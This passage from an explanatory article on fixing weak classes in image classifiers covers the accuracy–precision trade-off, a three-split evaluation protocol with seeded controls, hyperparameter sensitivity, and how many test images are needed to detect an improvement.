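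Worst-class accuracy is also what matters to someone who wants to help a weak class, although a model chosen for its high score on the validation images will tend to do a little worse on others. But worst-class accuracy does not measure false alarms. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's answers for a class that are correct. Suppose a repair raises the number of steaks that a classifier recognises from 60 to 80 out of 100, but also raises the number of other dishes it calls steak from 20 to 80. Class accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, while precision falls from 75% to 50%.

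### A test protocol

A developer can guard against most of these problems by splitting the labelled images held out from training into three sets before looking at any results.

1. Choose the weak class on the first set. Its score there is probably too low, so it should not serve as the baseline.
2. Design the repair on the second set. This includes finding the cue, choosing the settings and deciding when to stop training.
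3. Train the repaired model several times with different random seeds. Train a control just as often, with the same amount of retraining but without the step that targets the cue.
4. Score the original, repaired and control models once on the third set. Report the number of correct images in every class, the precision of the target class, and its accuracy with and without each suspected cue.
5. Repeat the scoring on images from a later date or another place, and again after any further fine-tuning.

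The second step needs as much care for the control as for the repair. Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of settings can cut worst-group accuracy by over 70%. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained the best three with three seeds each.

Keeping the third set untouched also matters for formal guarantees. Alavi derives an upper bound on a repaired model's error under the kinds of edit that the repair covers. The bound holds only if the images used to compute it were not used to find the cues, and it does not apply to cues that the search missed.

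The third set must also be large enough to detect the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in class accuracy from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 390 images of the class to test the original model and another 390 to test the repaired one. If both models are tested on the same images, and the repair corrects the predictions on 15% of them and introduces errors on 5%, about 155 images are enough.

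Many weak classes have far fewer images than that. The smallest classes in Flowers102 have 40 photographs each, including those for training, so dividing them further would leave almost none for testing. The developer would have to collect new photographs of the flower, and could keep some from a different season or garden for the outside test.
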